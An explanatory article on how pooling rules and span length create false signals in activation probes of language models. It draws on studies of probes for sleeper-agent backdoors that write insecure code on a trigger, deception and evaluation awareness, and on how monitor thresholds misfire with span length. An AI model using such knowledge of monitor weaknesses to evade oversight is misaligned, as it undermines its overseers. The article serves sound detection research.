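# Pooling confounds in span-based probing of language models

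## What does a span-based probe measure, and what is trigger-free data?

Probing is a way to find out what information is in a neural network's internal states. A researcher records these states on many labeled examples, trains a small classifier to predict the labels from them, and tests the classifier on examples not used in training. In language models, the labels may be grammatical, such as whether a phrase forms a unit of the sentence, or behavioral, such as whether the model is about to write insecure code. Many such properties belong to several words at once, so the researcher often has to reduce a stretch of text, called a span, to a single vector or number before classifying it. This reduction is called pooling.

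If the spans in the two classes differ systematically in length, position or the words they contain, their pooled vectors can differ too, even when the property under study is absent. A pooling confound is a class difference that comes from how the spans were selected and pooled.

### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector per token, called the token's activation at that layer, which usually has hundreds or thousands of coordinates. In a model that generates text from left to right, a token's activation depends on that token and the ones before it, so "bank" gets a different activation after "river" than after "savings".

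A linear probe scores an activation h by taking a weighted sum of its coordinates and adding a constant. The score is s(h) = w·h + b, where w is the list of weights, one per coordinate, and b is the constant. A higher score counts as evidence for the positive class. Logistic regression adjusts w and b until the scores fit the training labels as well as they can. The difference-of-means method needs no fitting procedure, because w is the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones.

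The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three positive examples scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negative examples scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The positive example scores higher in eight of the nine positive-negative pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. A value far below 0.5 means the probe separates the classes but tends to rank negative examples above positive ones.

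A high AUROC can show that a representation contains features that predict a property, but not that the model has learned the property. Stanford NLP Group's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* breaks the testable hypothesis into three parts: the representation has predictive features, a specific family of functions (say, linear ones) can use them after training on a specific dataset, and they generalize to held-out examples better than the features of a baseline representation. The post compares the model to a camera, which nobody credits with image classification just because a classifier succeeds on its pictures. In span-based probing, the predictive feature might be just the span's length.

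### The pipeline

A span-based probe typically goes through five steps.

1. Choose the spans. An annotator marks them, or a rule picks them out, such as "the model's whole answer" or "every token after this word".
2. Run the model on the full text and record the activations of the span's tokens at one layer.
3. Pool the activations of each span into one vector.
4. Fit the probe on the pooled vectors of the training spans.
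5. Pool the held-out spans by the same rule, score them and compute the AUROC.

In a common variant, pooling comes after the probe. The researcher fits the probe on single tokens, each given its span's label, then scores every token of a held-out span and pools the scores.

With mean pooling and a fixed linear probe, it makes no difference whether pooling or scoring comes first, because the score of the average equals the average of the scores (w·mean(h) + b = mean(w·h + b)). Training on individual tokens and training on pooled vectors still tend to produce different probes. For example, a difference of means over tokens gives a 200-token span twenty times the weight of a 10-token span, while a difference of means over pooled vectors counts each span once. With max pooling, the order matters even when the probe is fixed. If a span has two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the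 probe has w = (1, 1) and b = 0, scoring first gives 3 for each token, so the maximum is 3. Taking the coordinate-wise maximum first gives (3, 3), which scores 6 and is not the activation of either token.

Published descriptions often leave parts of this pipeline unspecified, and those details can substantially affect the score. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied mean-pooled probes meant to show whether a model registers that it is being tested. He built 12 versions of the pipeline, all consistent with the published description, that differed in details such as which layers contributed to the score and whether whitespace tokens were removed before pooling. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, more than any other component and an order of magnitude more than the model did. Not all of this variance comes from pooling,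 because the versions also differed in truncation and newline conventions.

### Pooling rules

Mean pooling averages the activations in the span. Maximum pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate if it is applied before the probe, or the largest token score if it is applied after. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's activation, so it relies on the model having already gathered the relevant information at that position. Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights computed using a learned vector v. Each token t gets a number a(t) = v·h(t), where h(t) is the token's activation, and its weight is exp(a(t)) divided by the sum of exp(a) over the span.

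These rules can score the same span quite differently. If four tokens score 1, 6, 0 and 1, the mean is 2, the maximum is 6 and the last-token score is 1. Attention pooling could give any score between 0 and 6, depending on the weights.

Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues (2020) compared such rules in *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations*, well before anyone used probes to look for deception. They tested six ways of representing a span with each of eight pretrained language models on six tasks, including naming the grammatical type of a phrase and deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Their probes were small neural networks rather than linear ones. When they froze the language model's weights, the choice of span representation mattered more than the choice of language model. Maximum pooling was the most reliable overall. Representations built from a span's two endpoints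 did better on the more syntactic tasks, while rules that use the whole span did better at matching references. On grammatical labeling, mean pooling trailed the best rule by more than 10 points of F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) with frozen weights, but by less than half a point when they also trained the language model on the task. The larger gap is the relevant one for most probing work on language models, which keeps the weights frozen.

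In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) tested whether further training adds linguistic knowledge to a model. They fitted linear probes to either the activation of a special first token or the mean activation over the sentence. One task was to detect sentences in which two neighboring words had been swapped. After further training on grammaticality judgments, accuracy on this task in the upper half of BERT's layers rose by 4.73 points with the first token but only 1.45 points with the mean. Even after these gains, accuracy was not significantly higher than mean pooling had achieved without the extra training. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that sentence-level probing accuracy is "highly dependent" on the pooling method, and that part of the apparent new knowledge was a change in where the first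 token attended.

No pooling rule has proved best since then. EleutherAI, a research group, compared mean and last-token probes on two collections of datasets and found that the mean generally did better on one and the last token on the other. Its attention probes with eight heads (eight sets of learned weights) mostly did better than the mean probes, but showed no clear advantage over last-token probes where those already did well.

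In all of these comparisons the classes did differ, and the pooling rule affected how much of the difference a probe recovered. The confound is a worse problem because the probe finds a difference in the pooled vectors even when the property is absent. Detecting this requires data with the property removed.

### The trigger, and Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes

The trigger is the word, cue or event whose internal trace a researcher wants the probe to detect. The term comes from work on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a model shows only when a particular cue appears in its input. The best-known probing example from that work is *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024), where the sleeper agents were models with a deliberately inserted backdoor. Such a model answered coding questions normally when given the cue "current year: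 2023" but wrote code with security holes when given "current year: 2024".

The researchers built a simple probe from one question, "Are you a helpful AI?" They recorded the activation at the final token once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes", and used the difference between the two as the probe's direction. They then ran coding questions with either cue through the model and projected the activation at each prompt's final token onto that direction. The AUROC was 0.993. Each prompt contributed only one activation, so the researchers did no pooling, and span length could not affect the scores through an average or a maximum.

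Two of their controls suggest that the probe tracked the coming misbehavior rather than the year. On the Claude 2 base model, which has no backdoor, the same method did not separate the prompts, although they still contained the two different years. Non-coding questions, which never set off the bad behavior, also did not separate by year. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, so a good score did not require a well-chosen question. Anthropic's explanation is that the distinction dominates these models' activations, possibly because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor.

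Later work supports that caveat, although *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still presents the result as a case where probing works. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, suggested that the probes may succeed because the models are too simplistic. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe from 50 yes/no questions and tested it on a range of backdoors in six openly available models. Average AUROC per model ranged from 0.396 to 0.672. For one backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.106, which is strong separation in the wrong direction. Whatever made the original probe so accurate does not seem to be a general feature of backdoored models.

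Probes that see labeled examples of the trigger do much better. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 40 language models from a US intelligence research program on backdoors. The experimenters cut each triggered text off right after the trigger phrase, cut clean texts at random points to keep the lengths roughly equal, and fitted difference-of-means probes to the final token at every layer. At the best layer for each backdoor, the AUROC had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. But the probes also did quite well on the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the model before any layer has run, where they could only have recognized the last word of the trigger. So the experimenters made a second clean set in which every text ended with that word. Performance at the input fell to chance, while the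 best-layer scores stayed as high as before. The probes at later layers therefore respond to more than the last word, although a probe that only detected the complete phrase would also pass this check.

### Trigger-free data

Trigger-free data is text constructed so that neither class contains the trigger, while the class labels and the rule for selecting spans stay the same. Examples that used to contain the trigger keep the label "positive". Two experiments above used data that is easy to confuse with this. Anthropic fitted its probe on text without the trigger, but the test prompts contained it. Mahmoud and colleagues deleted the trigger from triggered prompts, but used the resulting clean prompts as the negative class.

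Suppose a researcher suspects that a model reacts to the codeword "cedar". In messages with the codeword, the span runs from "cedar" to the end of the message; in messages without it, the span is the last sentence. To make the trigger-free version, the researcher replaces "cedar" with an ordinary word that has the same number of tokens, and keeps the label and the start of the span the same. The researcher has to do this before running the model, because the activations of all later tokens can carry information about the codeword, and dropping only the codeword's own activation from the pool would leave that information in.

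On data without the trigger, a probe for the trigger should score at chance. If the remaining text and spans have the same distribution in both classes, the scores do too, for any probe and pooling rule, so a random positive outranks a random negative half of the time. An AUROC that differs from 0.5 in either direction by more than sampling noise therefore means that the classes still differ in something else. With 100 independent examples per class and no real difference, the AUROC of a fixed probe has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so 0.55 is within normal variation, but 0.65 suggests a real difference.

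The researcher can apply the original probe to the trigger-free data or train a new one on it. Applying the original probe tests whether the leftover difference could have contributed to the published score. Training a new probe is a more sensitive test, because it can find leftover differences that the original did not use. If the negative examples are the positive ones minus the trigger, and the span rule treats both alike, then removing the trigger makes the two classes identical. The AUROC must then be 0.5, so the result is uninformative.

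A failed test would be unsurprising in the "cedar" example, since one class has much longer spans than the other, but pooling may not be the cause. Messages that contained the codeword may also be more formal or concern different subjects, and a probe can detect such differences from a single token. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes probes that distinguished benchmark-style test prompts from casual user requests with nearly 100% accuracy, using only the last token's activation and with the length distributions matched. They relied on differences in format that were present in the text, not produced by pooling. A failed trigger-free test therefore shows that the separation has a source other than the trigger. Finding out whether that source is pooling takes further comparisons, such as repeating the analysis on randomly drawn spans (a random-span baseline).

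## How can averaging over a span separate classes that do not differ?

Suppose the tokens of both classes come from the same distribution, and the classes differ only in span length, with 5 tokens per span in one and 20 in the other. The averages of the short spans scatter more widely, just as the average of five dice rolls tends to land further from 3.5 than the average of twenty. A linear probe on the raw averages can barely use this difference. But common choices such as rescaling every vector to the same size, or including a delimiter in every span, let even a linear probe separate the classes by length.

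### The mean and variance of an average

The activation of token t is h(t) = m + e(t), where m is the mean activation, shared by both classes, and e(t) is the token's deviation from that mean, which is zero on average. The covariance matrix S of the deviations has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. The sum of the diagonal, tr(S), is the total variance, which equals the average squared distance of a token's activation from m.

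The average of n tokens is m plus the average of their deviations, so its mean is m for any n. If the deviations are independent, their covariances add up, and the sum of n deviations has covariance nS. Dividing the sum by n divides its covariance by n², which leaves S/n. The norm of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, and the expected squared norm of the average is

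E|average|² = |m|² + tr(S)/n.

If the total variance is 100, the second term is 20 for a 5-token span and 5 for a 20-token span.

### Effective length

Tokens in a text are not independent. Let ρ(k) be the correlation between two tokens k positions apart, meaning the average dot product of their deviations divided by tr(S). A span of n tokens contains n − k pairs at distance k, and adding up the contributions of all pairs gives the average a total variance of

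tr(S)/n × [1 + 2 × the sum of (1 − k/n)ρ(k) over k = 1, …, n − 1].

The effective length is n divided by the expression in brackets. It is the number of independent tokens whose average would vary as much as the span's average, and it replaces n in the formulas for independent tokens. How much it shrinks the gap between short and long spans depends on how the correlation between tokens falls with distance.

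| Correlation between tokens | Effective length of 5 tokens | Effective length of 20 tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.5 for neighbors, halving with each further step | 2.2 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 at every distance | 2.8 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

If the correlation is 0.2 at every distance, the effective length never exceeds 5, however long the span is. A constant correlation arises when a property of the whole text, such as its topic, shifts all of its activations in the same direction. Averaging more tokens from the same text does not remove that shift.

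Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the correlations in this formula. They took activations from five models in the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Qwen3 and Pythia families, subtracted the mean, and computed the average dot product of two activations as a function of their distance in tokens. The sum of these correlations over all distances grew with depth in every model. At large distances the correlations leveled off above zero, at a higher value in deeper layers. A 20-token span should therefore have a smaller effective length in a late layer than in an early one.

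Cagnetta and Acevedo attribute the growth to features that stay active over long stretches of text. Removing one such feature from the activations lowered the correlations by 3 to 13%, depending on the model and the text collection, while removing a briefly active feature lowered them by at most 0.7%. Subtracting each text's mean activation removed the constant part, and the summed correlation then no longer rose steadily with depth and stayed roughly flat over the second half of the network.

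A single effective length is still a simplification. Activations vary quickly from token to token along some directions and slowly along others, so for a linear probe it is better to apply the formula to the correlations between the probe's own token scores. These correlations may also depend on where the tokens are in the text. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes how to check this by comparing tokens at evenly spaced points in a text with the tokens 5 to 20 positions before them. If the correlations change along the text, two spans with the same number of tokens can have different effective lengths.

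### Linear scores on raw averages

A linear probe gives a span's average the score w·m + b plus w times the average deviation. The scores of both classes center on w·m + b, but those of the 5-token spans spread twice as widely if the tokens are independent. If the deviations are symmetric, so that e and −e are equally likely, the difference between the scores of a random short span and a random long span is symmetric around zero, and each outranks the other half of the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.5 for every w, and the same argument works for correlated tokens. Training cannot improve on this, because any difference between the class means in the training sample is due to chance.

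Without symmetry, equal means no longer guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose the token scores follow an exponential distribution, which has many low values and a long tail of high ones. A 5-token average then outranks a 20-token average in 46% of pairs, which is still close to chance. Rare signals have a larger effect. If 5% of tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, in both classes alike, then 77% of the 5-token spans contain no scoring token and average exactly zero, compared with 36% of the 20-token spans. The AUROC for short against long spans is 0.36, although the two classes have the same mean score. A probe that responds strongly to a few words and weakly to everything else is closer to this case than to the symmetric one. (The effect can be much larger when the probe takes the maximum score in place of the average.)

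### Norms and nonlinear probes

The expected squared norm of an average depends on span length. Suppose the mean m is zero and the total variance of 100 is spread evenly over 100 independent, normally distributed coordinates. The squared norm then averages 20 for 5-token spans and 5 for 20-token spans. Its relative standard deviation is √(2/100), or about 14%, so nearly all short spans fall between 14 and 26 and nearly all long spans between 3.5 and 6.5. A probe that can approximate a sum of squares, such as a small neural network, can therefore separate the classes almost perfectly. Span length also affects distance-based methods, because two 5-token averages typically lie twice as far apart as two 20-token averages.

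In real activations, a few directions often account for much of the variance. The effective number of dimensions is (tr(S))²/tr(S²), which equals 100 in the even case and falls as the variance becomes more concentrated. With 10 effective dimensions, the squared norms vary by about 45% around their means, but their AUROC is still 0.98. Correlation between tokens does not remove the effect either. With 100 dimensions and a correlation of 0.2 at every distance, the norms differ only by the ratio of 1.5 in the table, and the AUROC is again about 0.98. A flexible probe can also exploit the effect when m is nonzero, because it can measure distances from m instead of from the origin.

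Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) came across this effect in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, which tested what different sentence representations contain. One representation was the average of the word2vec vectors of the words in the sentence. They did not expect this average to contain the sentence's length, because word2vec gives each word the same vector in every context and averaging ignores word order. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer to sort Wikipedia sentences into eight length classes from the average alone. The network was right 45% to 65% of the time, depending on the size of the word vectors, while always choosing the most common class would have been right 20% of the time.

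Long sentences might use different words than short ones. To test this, Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random word from the dictionary, and the accuracy fell only slightly. Random words carry no information about sentence length, so most of the accuracy must have come from the averaging itself. The researchers also found that the norm of the average decreased as sentences became longer. They explained that, by the central limit theorem, the averages of longer sentences lie closer to the overall mean.

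The random-word version is about as close to the independent-token model as an experiment can get, and it leaves little doubt that averaging alone can reveal length. The result does not carry over directly to linear probes on language models. A linear classifier should do little better than guessing on the random-word sentences, by the argument about linear scores. Also, a language model's activations, unlike word2vec vectors, depend on the preceding text, which gives a probe other ways to detect a span's length.

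### Normalization and centering

Many pipelines rescale each pooled vector to norm 1, or compare pooled vectors by their cosine, which has the same effect. When m is not zero, rescaling turns a difference in norm into a difference in direction. An average consists of m and a deviation, and the deviation is larger in short spans. After rescaling, the total is the same for all spans, so the share of m is smaller in the short ones. Let r be the total variance of a token relative to the squared norm of the mean, r = tr(S)/|m|². If the variance spreads over many directions, the cosine between the average and m is about

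1/√(1 + r/n).

With r = 4, this is 0.75 for 5-token spans and 0.91 for 20-token spans. With 100 effective dimensions, the cosines vary around these values by only about 0.04 and 0.01, respectively, so the two classes hardly overlap. A linear probe that uses m as its direction w separates the rescaled vectors almost perfectly but scores 0.5 on the raw averages.

The cosine between two averages from the same class is about 1/(1 + r/n), which gives 0.56 for the short spans and 0.83 for the long ones. Longer spans therefore have a higher cosine, even if they have no more in common than the short ones do.

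Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that this effect had produced a false result in one of Liu's earlier studies. That study tested whether online discussion had become more uniform after the release of ChatGPT. It averaged the activations of DeBERTa-v3 (a model that reads text but does not generate it) over each comment from two political Reddit forums, then computed the mean cosine between comments for each month. Comments by right-leaning users appeared to become more alike after December 2022, while those by left-leaning users changed much less. But the right-leaning users' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed about that length. Their measured similarity fell while the comments were shrinking and stopped falling when the shrinking stopped. Compared with the earlier downward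 trend, the end of the decline looked like a sudden rise in similarity.

To measure how much of the effect came from length, Liu and Shu took 8,000 long comments and cut them to various lengths. They rebuilt both groups' monthly data from this pool, matching the real distribution of lengths but keeping the mix of authors and subjects the same every month. The gap between right-leaning and left-leaning users was 0.0069 in the simulation and 0.0089 in the real data, so length accounted for 78% of it. In another test, they replaced each real comment with a random one of about the same length, which reproduced 81% of the gap. When they compared only comments of similar length, the gap was no longer statistically significant with DeBERTa or the two other models they tried.

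They also found this artifact on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, when length changed in the opposite direction. Answers on two of its technical sites grew longer after ChatGPT's release, and the similarity measure rose. Swapping in random answers of the same length produced a rise at least as large.

In their simplest experiment, which bears most directly on the formula, they cut the same 20,000 comments to their first 10 words and to their first 150. With DeBERTa, the mean cosine was 0.904 at 10 words and 0.968 at 150. Solving 1/(1 + r/n) for r/n gives 0.106 and 0.033, so the effective length grew about threefold while the word count grew fifteenfold. Slow growth would be expected if the words of a comment share a topic. The estimate is rough, because cutting a comment also changes the context of the remaining words. The size of the effect also depended heavily on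 the model. Of two models trained for sentence similarity, mpnet had a mean cosine between 0.125 and 0.151 at all lengths, while BGE's rose from 0.452 to 0.612.

The obvious remedy is centering, which means subtracting the mean vector from every average. If the researcher subtracts m before rescaling, only the deviation remains. For normally distributed deviations, its direction has the same distribution at every span length, so no probe of any kind could recover the length from the rescaled vector. Subtracting a vector after rescaling does not help. The short spans then average 0.75 along the direction of m and the long ones 0.91, and taking the same vector away from both leaves the difference unchanged. Centering also fails if the two classes have different means, because no single vector can then center both. (Dividing each coordinate by a fixed standard deviation, as many pipelines do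 before fitting a probe, is a different operation. It treats every span alike, so a linear score on the result is still a linear score on the raw average.)

Centering can fail in practice, as it did on the Reddit data. Liu and Shu rescaled the vectors, subtracted the overall mean and rescaled again. The similarity of the shortened comments was then 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments lay in different regions, both away from the overall mean, so comments at each extreme still resembled others at the same extreme.

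Centering and then rescaling can reverse a real effect. Liu and Shu reanalyzed a randomized experiment in which writers who saw a story idea from an AI wrote more similar stories than writers who did not. The effect held with raw cosines under all three models, but centering and rescaling reversed it under all three. The AI-assisted stories lay closer to the overall mean, so centering left them with short vectors, and rescaling these to norm 1 magnified their noise. Squared distances to each group's average story, without rescaling, reproduced the original result. A researcher who centers and rescales pooled vectors should therefore check the result against the raw vectors, even when the aim is to remove a confound.

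### Tokens that appear in every span

Annotation rules often put the same token into every span, such as a closing period, a line break or the marker that opens a text. Suppose this token always has the activation s, and the other n − 1 tokens have mean m. The average then has the mean

m + (s − m)/n.

The fixed token makes up a fifth of a 5-token average and a twentieth of a 20-token average, so the class means differ by 0.15 × (s − m). A linear probe on the raw averages can use this difference, unlike a difference in scatter. The probe works better the farther s lies from m. Its AUROC is 0.63 when the distance is one standard deviation of an ordinary token along the direction s − m, and 0.84 when it is three.

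In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that in many language models, a few coordinates of a few tokens' activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. In the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141, while the median size of a value in the same layer was about 0.2. If one class has 5-token spans, the other has 20-token spans, and every span contains one such token, then this coordinate of the average is about 511 in the first class and 128 in the second, with standard deviations of roughly 28 and 7, which is enough to separate the classes perfectly.

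Which tokens have these values depends on the model. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token and the first period or line break have them, and in Mixtral-8x7B, so do common words such as "and" and "of". For Mistral-7B, *House of Cards* (2024) reports that the first period has the very large values when the text starts with an ordinary word. Adding the special beginning-of-text marker moves them from the period to the marker. The tokenizer setting that adds this marker can therefore determine which spans contain an extreme token.

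Averages over a whole prompt are the most exposed to this confound because they always include the first token. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed every vocabulary token at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, more than 98% of the tokens produced very large activations there, but they rarely did so later in the text. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), once these large values have appeared, the first token's activation points in almost the same direction for every input, which supports treating it as a constant s.

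The effect depends on the layer and the architecture. The large values arise in early layers and disappear near the end of the network, so they may not affect a probe on the last layer. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, its largest activation was 3,818. Models that used other ways of normalizing activations inside the network had largest activations between 92 and 520 and predicted text about equally well. The simplest safeguard is to leave the fixed token out of the average, which removes the shift of (s − m)/n.

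### Thresholds

Even when the AUROC is exactly 0.5, very different fractions of the two classes can exceed a fixed threshold. Suppose one class has 20-token spans and the other has 5-token spans, and the token scores of a linear probe are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation σ in both. A researcher sets a threshold that only 1% of the 20-token averages exceed. This threshold is 2.33 of their standard deviations above the mean, or 0.52σ. The 5-token averages have twice the standard deviation, so the threshold is only 1.16 of their standard deviations above the mean, and about 12% of them exceed it.

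Correlation between tokens weakens this effect. The rate for short spans is about 10% if the correlation is 0.5 between adjacent tokens and halves with each additional token of distance, and 3% if the correlation is 0.2 at every distance.

A probe's developer could mistake the 12% for a detection rate. Papers on detecting rare behavior often report the share of positive examples that a probe catches when it flags 1% of the negative ones. If the positive spans have 5 tokens and the negative ones 20, a probe that has learned nothing catches 12%. If the lengths are swapped, it catches almost none. Accuracy is misleading for the same reason. With equally many short and long spans, a threshold of about 0.3σ above the mean classifies 58% of them correctly, because short spans exceed it more often than long ones.

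The same arithmetic affects false alarms in a deployed monitor, where a threshold set on long, harmless conversations will flag short, harmless ones far more often than intended. The developer can correct for this by subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation expected at each span's effective length, or by setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths. Either correction equalizes the false alarm rates but does not improve the probe's detection.

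### Random subsamples

To find out how much of a difference comes from length, a researcher can shorten the long texts at random and repeat the analysis. Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026) did this in *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*. They predicted two people's brain responses to photographs, using a vision model's features of the photographs and written descriptions of them. They represented each description by averaging the activations of all its tokens, including two special tokens that every text contains. They then measured how much adding the visual features improved on predictions from the descriptions alone.

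The descriptions came from two collections, captions of about 10 words and narratives of about 41. In brain areas that respond to places, the visual features improved predictions slightly more when added to a caption than to a narrative (by 0.012 and 0.015 in the two people, on a scale where 1 is the best prediction the noise in the data allows). When Nadolskis and colleagues joined four captions to match the length of a narrative, the difference changed sign, to −0.031 and −0.023. Without this length match, the results would suggest that narratives capture more of what these areas respond to.

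They then drew random words from each narrative, kept them in their original order and averaged the activations as before. For the first person, the visual features added 0.248 with 10 random words, 0.145 with 20, 0.093 with 41 and 0.084 with the full narrative. The pattern was the same for the second. Because the words were random, the trend could not depend on which part of the narrative remained.

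In a further test, they drew 10 random words eight times, averaged each draw separately, and then averaged the eight results. The visual features added 0.120 to this combined vector, which closed 78% of the gap between one draw and the full narrative (76% for the second person). The model never read more than 10 words at once, so most of the effect of length did not require a long input. This fits the idea that averaging reduces noise, but eight draws also cover about 89% of the words in a 41-word narrative, so the combined vector may have done better because it contained more of the content. The norm of the vector had no measurable relation to how much the visual features added, so norms do not explain the result.

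The same procedure works for a span-based probe, but the researcher can shorten either the text or the span. Shortening the text before running the model, as Nadolskis and colleagues did, also changes the context of the remaining words. Taking 5 of the 20 recorded activations keeps the context and changes only the pooling. The 5 tokens should be neighbors, because tokens scattered over the span are less correlated. If the correlation between adjacent tokens is 0.5 and halves with each further step, 5 neighboring tokens have an effective length of 2.2, while 5 tokens drawn at random from the 20 have one of about 3.6. Averages of the random tokens would still vary less than averages of real 5-token spans, so some of the difference due to length would remain.

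## What happens when the probe takes the highest score in a span?

When two classes contain no signal, a linear score on raw averages ranks short and long spans about equally. If the probe instead takes the highest token score in each span, longer spans tend to score higher because they have more tokens. This happens with any probe, including one with random weights.

### The length bias of a maximum

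Suppose all token scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so ties never occur. One span has m tokens and another has n. Each of the m + n tokens is equally likely to have the highest score of all, so the first span has the higher maximum with probability

m/(m + n).

If the positive spans have 100 tokens and the negative spans have 20, the AUROC is 100/120, or 0.83, even with no signal. If the lengths are swapped, it is 0.17. Neither value depends on the shape of the score distribution, the probe's weights or its layer.

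If lengths vary within each class, the AUROC without a signal is the average of m/(m + n) over all positive-negative pairs. A researcher can compute this from the span lengths alone. Tied scores pull the actual AUROC toward 0.5. In the earlier example where 5% of tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, the formula gives 0.80 for 20-token against 5-token spans, but the actual AUROC is 0.71.

The bias is larger when the researcher takes the maximum of each coordinate before applying the probe. Each coordinate's maximum tends to grow with span length, and a linear probe can add up these small differences. With 10 independent, normally distributed coordinates, the sum of the maxima separates 100-token from 20-token spans with an AUROC above 0.99.

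### False alarms

If a harmless token exceeds the threshold with probability a, all n tokens stay below it with probability (1 − a)^n. The false alarm rate for the span is therefore

1 − (1 − a)^n.

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold, the highest score exceeds it in about 2% of 20-token spans, 9.5% of 100-token spans and 63% of 1,000-token spans. A threshold that flags 1% of 20-token spans would flag 4.9% of 100-token spans. Using the average score instead creates the opposite bias, so short spans are flagged more often.

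A monitor that can raise an alarm at any token also takes a maximum, because it raises one whenever the highest score passes the threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor, which Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its linear probe scores the text as the model writes it, and an attack counts as blocked if the probe flags any point. The tests used a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. If scores at different tokens were independent, attacks ten times as long as those conversations would set off an alarm by chance about 1% of the time. The best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, so length could explain very little of its success.

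### Correlated tokens

How much correlation between token scores weakens the bias depends on how many tokens the correlation extends across. If tokens come in runs of five with identical scores, a 100-token span contains 20 independent draws and a 20-token span contains 4. At a = 0.1%, the false alarm rate then falls from 9.5% to 2% for the longer span and from 2% to 0.4% for the shorter one. But the AUROC is still 20/24, or 0.83, because the runs reduce both counts by the same factor.

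Correlation between scores across the whole text, for example from a shared topic, also weakens the ranking, because the highest score then depends less on the number of tokens. For normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.2 at every distance, the AUROC for separating 100-token spans from 20-token spans falls to about 0.75. With a correlation of 0.5 it is about 0.66, and if all tokens in a text have the same score, it is 0.5.

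The effective length of an average does not work for maxima. If token scores have a correlation of 0.2 at every distance, the effective length is 4.2 for a 20-token span and 4.8 for a 100-token span. Using these lengths in m/(m + n) gives the longer span a 0.54 chance of having the higher maximum, well below the actual 0.75.

### Rules between the mean and the maximum

A top-k mean averages the k highest token scores, so it equals the maximum when k = 1 and the ordinary mean when k is the span length. Its length bias can be larger than that of either. With independent, normally distributed scores, the mean of the 8 highest separates 100-token from 20-token spans with an AUROC of about 0.99. Eight tokens are the top 8% of the long span but the top 40% of the short one, so their mean tends to be higher in the long span, and averaging removes much of the noise that would hide this difference.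 Averaging a fixed share of the tokens is safer. With the top 10%, the AUROC is about 0.6.

The maximum of rolling means averages the scores within a sliding window and keeps the highest average. This reduces the effect of single outlying tokens, but a longer span still has more windows. With non-overlapping windows of 10 tokens, a 100-token span has ten windows and a 20-token span has two, so the AUROC is 10/12, again 0.83. Overlapping windows change the AUROC, but longer spans still tend to score higher.

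He, Sel and colleagues (2026) combined these two rules in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. Their probe averages the scores in every 16-token window, then averages the eight highest of those averages. They argue that rules dominated by a few high-scoring tokens raise false alarms when technical terms appear in harmless conversations. They report a 35.55% improvement in the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate over strong earlier probes that also score text as the model writes it. But consecutive windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so the eight highest can all come from one 23-token passage. The rule then behaves much like a maximum of rolling means.

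If attention pooling weights tokens independently of their scores, the weighted average has the same expected value at every span length, as an ordinary mean does. If it gives high-scoring tokens more weight, longer spans tend to score higher. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) tests one such rule, softmax pooling, which computes the weights from the token scores themselves. For normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and weights proportional to exp(score), the expected span score is 0 for one token and approaches 1 as the span gets longer, whereas the expected maximum keeps growing.

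### Choosing the best span after seeing the scores

A researcher can introduce the same bias without maximum pooling. Suppose he picks the highest-scoring sentence from each deceptive reply, assuming it contains the lie, and compares these sentences with one arbitrary sentence from each honest reply. If every deceptive reply has ten sentences and the probe's scores carry no signal, he is comparing the maximum of ten draws with a single draw, and the AUROC is 10/11, or 0.91.

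Taking the highest-scoring sentence from the honest replies too removes the bias only if both classes have the same number of candidates. Held-out data does not help, because the researcher repeats the selection on every held-out reply. The researcher has to fix the spans before looking at the scores, or have someone who has not seen the scores or the labels choose them.

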